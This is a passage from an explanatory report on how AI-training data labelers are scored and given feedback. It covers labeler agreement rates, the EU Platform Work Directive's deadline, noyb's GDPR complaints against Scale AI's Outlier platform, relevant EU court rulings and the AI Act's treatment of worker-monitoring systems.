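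Labelers agreed with researchers on about 77 percent of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on about 73 percent. A labeler who differed from a researcher on 23 of 100 pairs was therefore doing about as well as another researcher would, and telling her that she had made 23 errors would have treated ordinary disagreement as failure. The project had no group without feedback, so its good agreement figures can't show what effect the feedback had.

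OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT (2022). Its account describes a screening test, training, written instructions and a chat room for questions, but gives much less detail about what each contractor learned about their own mistakes. Anthropic instead chose the crowd workers for its 2022 preference data partly by spot-checking how well they wrote. Its researchers agreed with these workers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The workers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so Anthropic had no written standard for correcting most of their choices.

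The largest laboratories seem to have published nothing as specific about the labelers who worked on their 2025 and 2026 models. Much of what outsiders know comes from contractors, including the reviewers' instructions that became public with the OpenAI dismissals. IBM's comparison of direct and relayed feedback is a rare exception. A developer could publish what its labelers see and how they can object without revealing any gold questions.

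### The Platform Work Directive

An EU directive requires member states to pass laws with a given effect. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave them until December 2, 2026. All but four missed it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted only Italy, Estonia and Slovakia. About half of the other countries were debating bills, and France was still drafting one.

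A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has passed a law implementing it. She can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, but that is slower and less certain.

The directive covers platform work done entirely online, as well as the driving and courier work that most press coverage is about. It applies to work done in the EU even if the company is based elsewhere. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees, which matters for labelers because platforms such as Outlier treat them as independent contractors. It is less clear whether an outsourcing company that employs raters by the hour counts as a platform.

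The European Commission's summary, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), lists rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. For a labeler, the directive's main requirements are these:

- The platform has to tell her what kinds of data it uses to monitor and evaluate her, and which factors count most in automated decisions.
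- A person, not software, has to decide to suspend or close her account.
- She has to receive written reasons for a suspension or a refusal to pay, no later than the day it takes effect.
- If she asks for a review, the platform has to reply within two weeks.

A system that scores labelers on gold questions seems to count as automated monitoring, since its purpose is to evaluate their work electronically. The former Outlier worker who waited three months for a manager to lift a suspension would have had a strong complaint if these rules had applied. But the rules don't require a platform to teach labelers. A vendor could send a correct statement of reasons, such as "accuracy below 75 percent on two tests", that doesn't help the labeler improve.

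### The complaints against Scale AI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on the new directive. It lets people get a copy of the data a company holds about them, normally within a month.

Several Outlier workers say they requested their data and got no answer. On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) accuses the company of invasive tracking and compulsory biometric checks. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) lists the unanswered data requests as a third grievance. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports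 that four workers had made such requests.

The tracking allegations have received most of the attention. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the French complaint describes a tool that logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, says that noyb has also asked regulators to examine how the platform assigns tasks. The data requests and the request to examine task assignment are more important for feedback, since they could show workers which scores affect their income.

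Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, obtains workers' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo and Popular AI wrote about them. Scale has no main office in the EU, so the complaints can't all go to one lead authority, and the four authorities may reach different conclusions.

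An Outlier notice from August 2026, which Popular AI examined, complicates Scale's reply about consent. The notice covers software that takes a picture of the worker's screen roughly once a minute on some projects, and Scale gives its "legitimate interests", not consent, as the legal basis. Workers can refuse the monitoring, but they then can't do paid work on those projects.

Under the same notice, automated detections can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single picture. Scale normally deletes the pictures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. An accused labeler needs to see the picture to answer the charge, so a company that acts on a picture should keep it until any appeal is over. Letting software alone decide to suspend a labeler would also conflict with the directive's requirement that a person decide. Of the four countries where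 noyb filed, only Italy appears to have met the directive's deadline.

### Do these rights cover gold answers and scoring rules?

A labeler's rights probably cover her own answers, her scores, any comments about her work, and an outline of how the platform uses them. They probably don't cover the gold questions and answers themselves. No European court seems to have decided this for data labelers, but two cases about people who were not labelers are helpful.

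Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that his written answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because they contained information about his knowledge and the examiner's opinion of it. The exam questions were not. The court added that the right to correct inaccurate data doesn't allow a candidate to correct wrong answers afterwards.

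By the same reasoning, a labeler could ask for the labels she gave, her accuracy and a reviewer's remark that she "flags too many medical questions". A gold answer describes a chatbot's reply, not the labeler. But information about her can be hard to separate from gold answers, because when items have only two possible labels, a list of her mistakes also reveals the gold answers.

A company might object that giving a labeler a copy of her data would harm its trade secrets or other people's rights, an objection the GDPR allows. It would still have to give her what it could, perhaps her error rates for each clause of the guideline and her individual results on questions it no longer uses. A vendor that keeps separate questions for teaching can disclose more about those.

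The other case concerns an Austrian woman who was unable to get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over an unintelligible formula. It also can't refuse simply by calling the method a trade secret, because a regulator or court has to weigh the competing interests.

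This part of the GDPR applies when a decision is fully automated and has a serious effect, such as loss of income. It may not apply if a manager actually considers each case. The directive also requires explanations for decisions that software only supports.

A platform could meet both sets of rules with a message such as: "We suspended your account because you scored below 75 percent on two tests of 50 questions. In most of your mistakes, you marked a safety warning as harmful. Ana Ruiz made this decision, and you can ask for a review." The message gives the cutoff and the pattern of mistakes, which the labeler needs in order to object, without revealing any gold answers. Some people who know the cutoff might do just enough to pass, but that seems much less harmful than leaving everyone to guess.

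### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they monitor or evaluate workers, or assign them tasks based on their behavior. Pannini and Benassi report that human oversight of these systems becomes compulsory in December 2027, and contrast this with the UK, which has no AI-specific legislation. Employers will also have to tell workers before using such a system.

Whether the Act covers a labeler's score will depend on how the company calculates it. A model that estimates whether a chatbot wrote her explanations is plainly an AI system. A rule that suspends everyone who gets less than 75 percent of gold questions right probably falls outside the Act because it uses only simple arithmetic, even though she could lose her job either way. She would then have to rely on the GDPR and the directive, neither of which depends on whether the software counts as AI.
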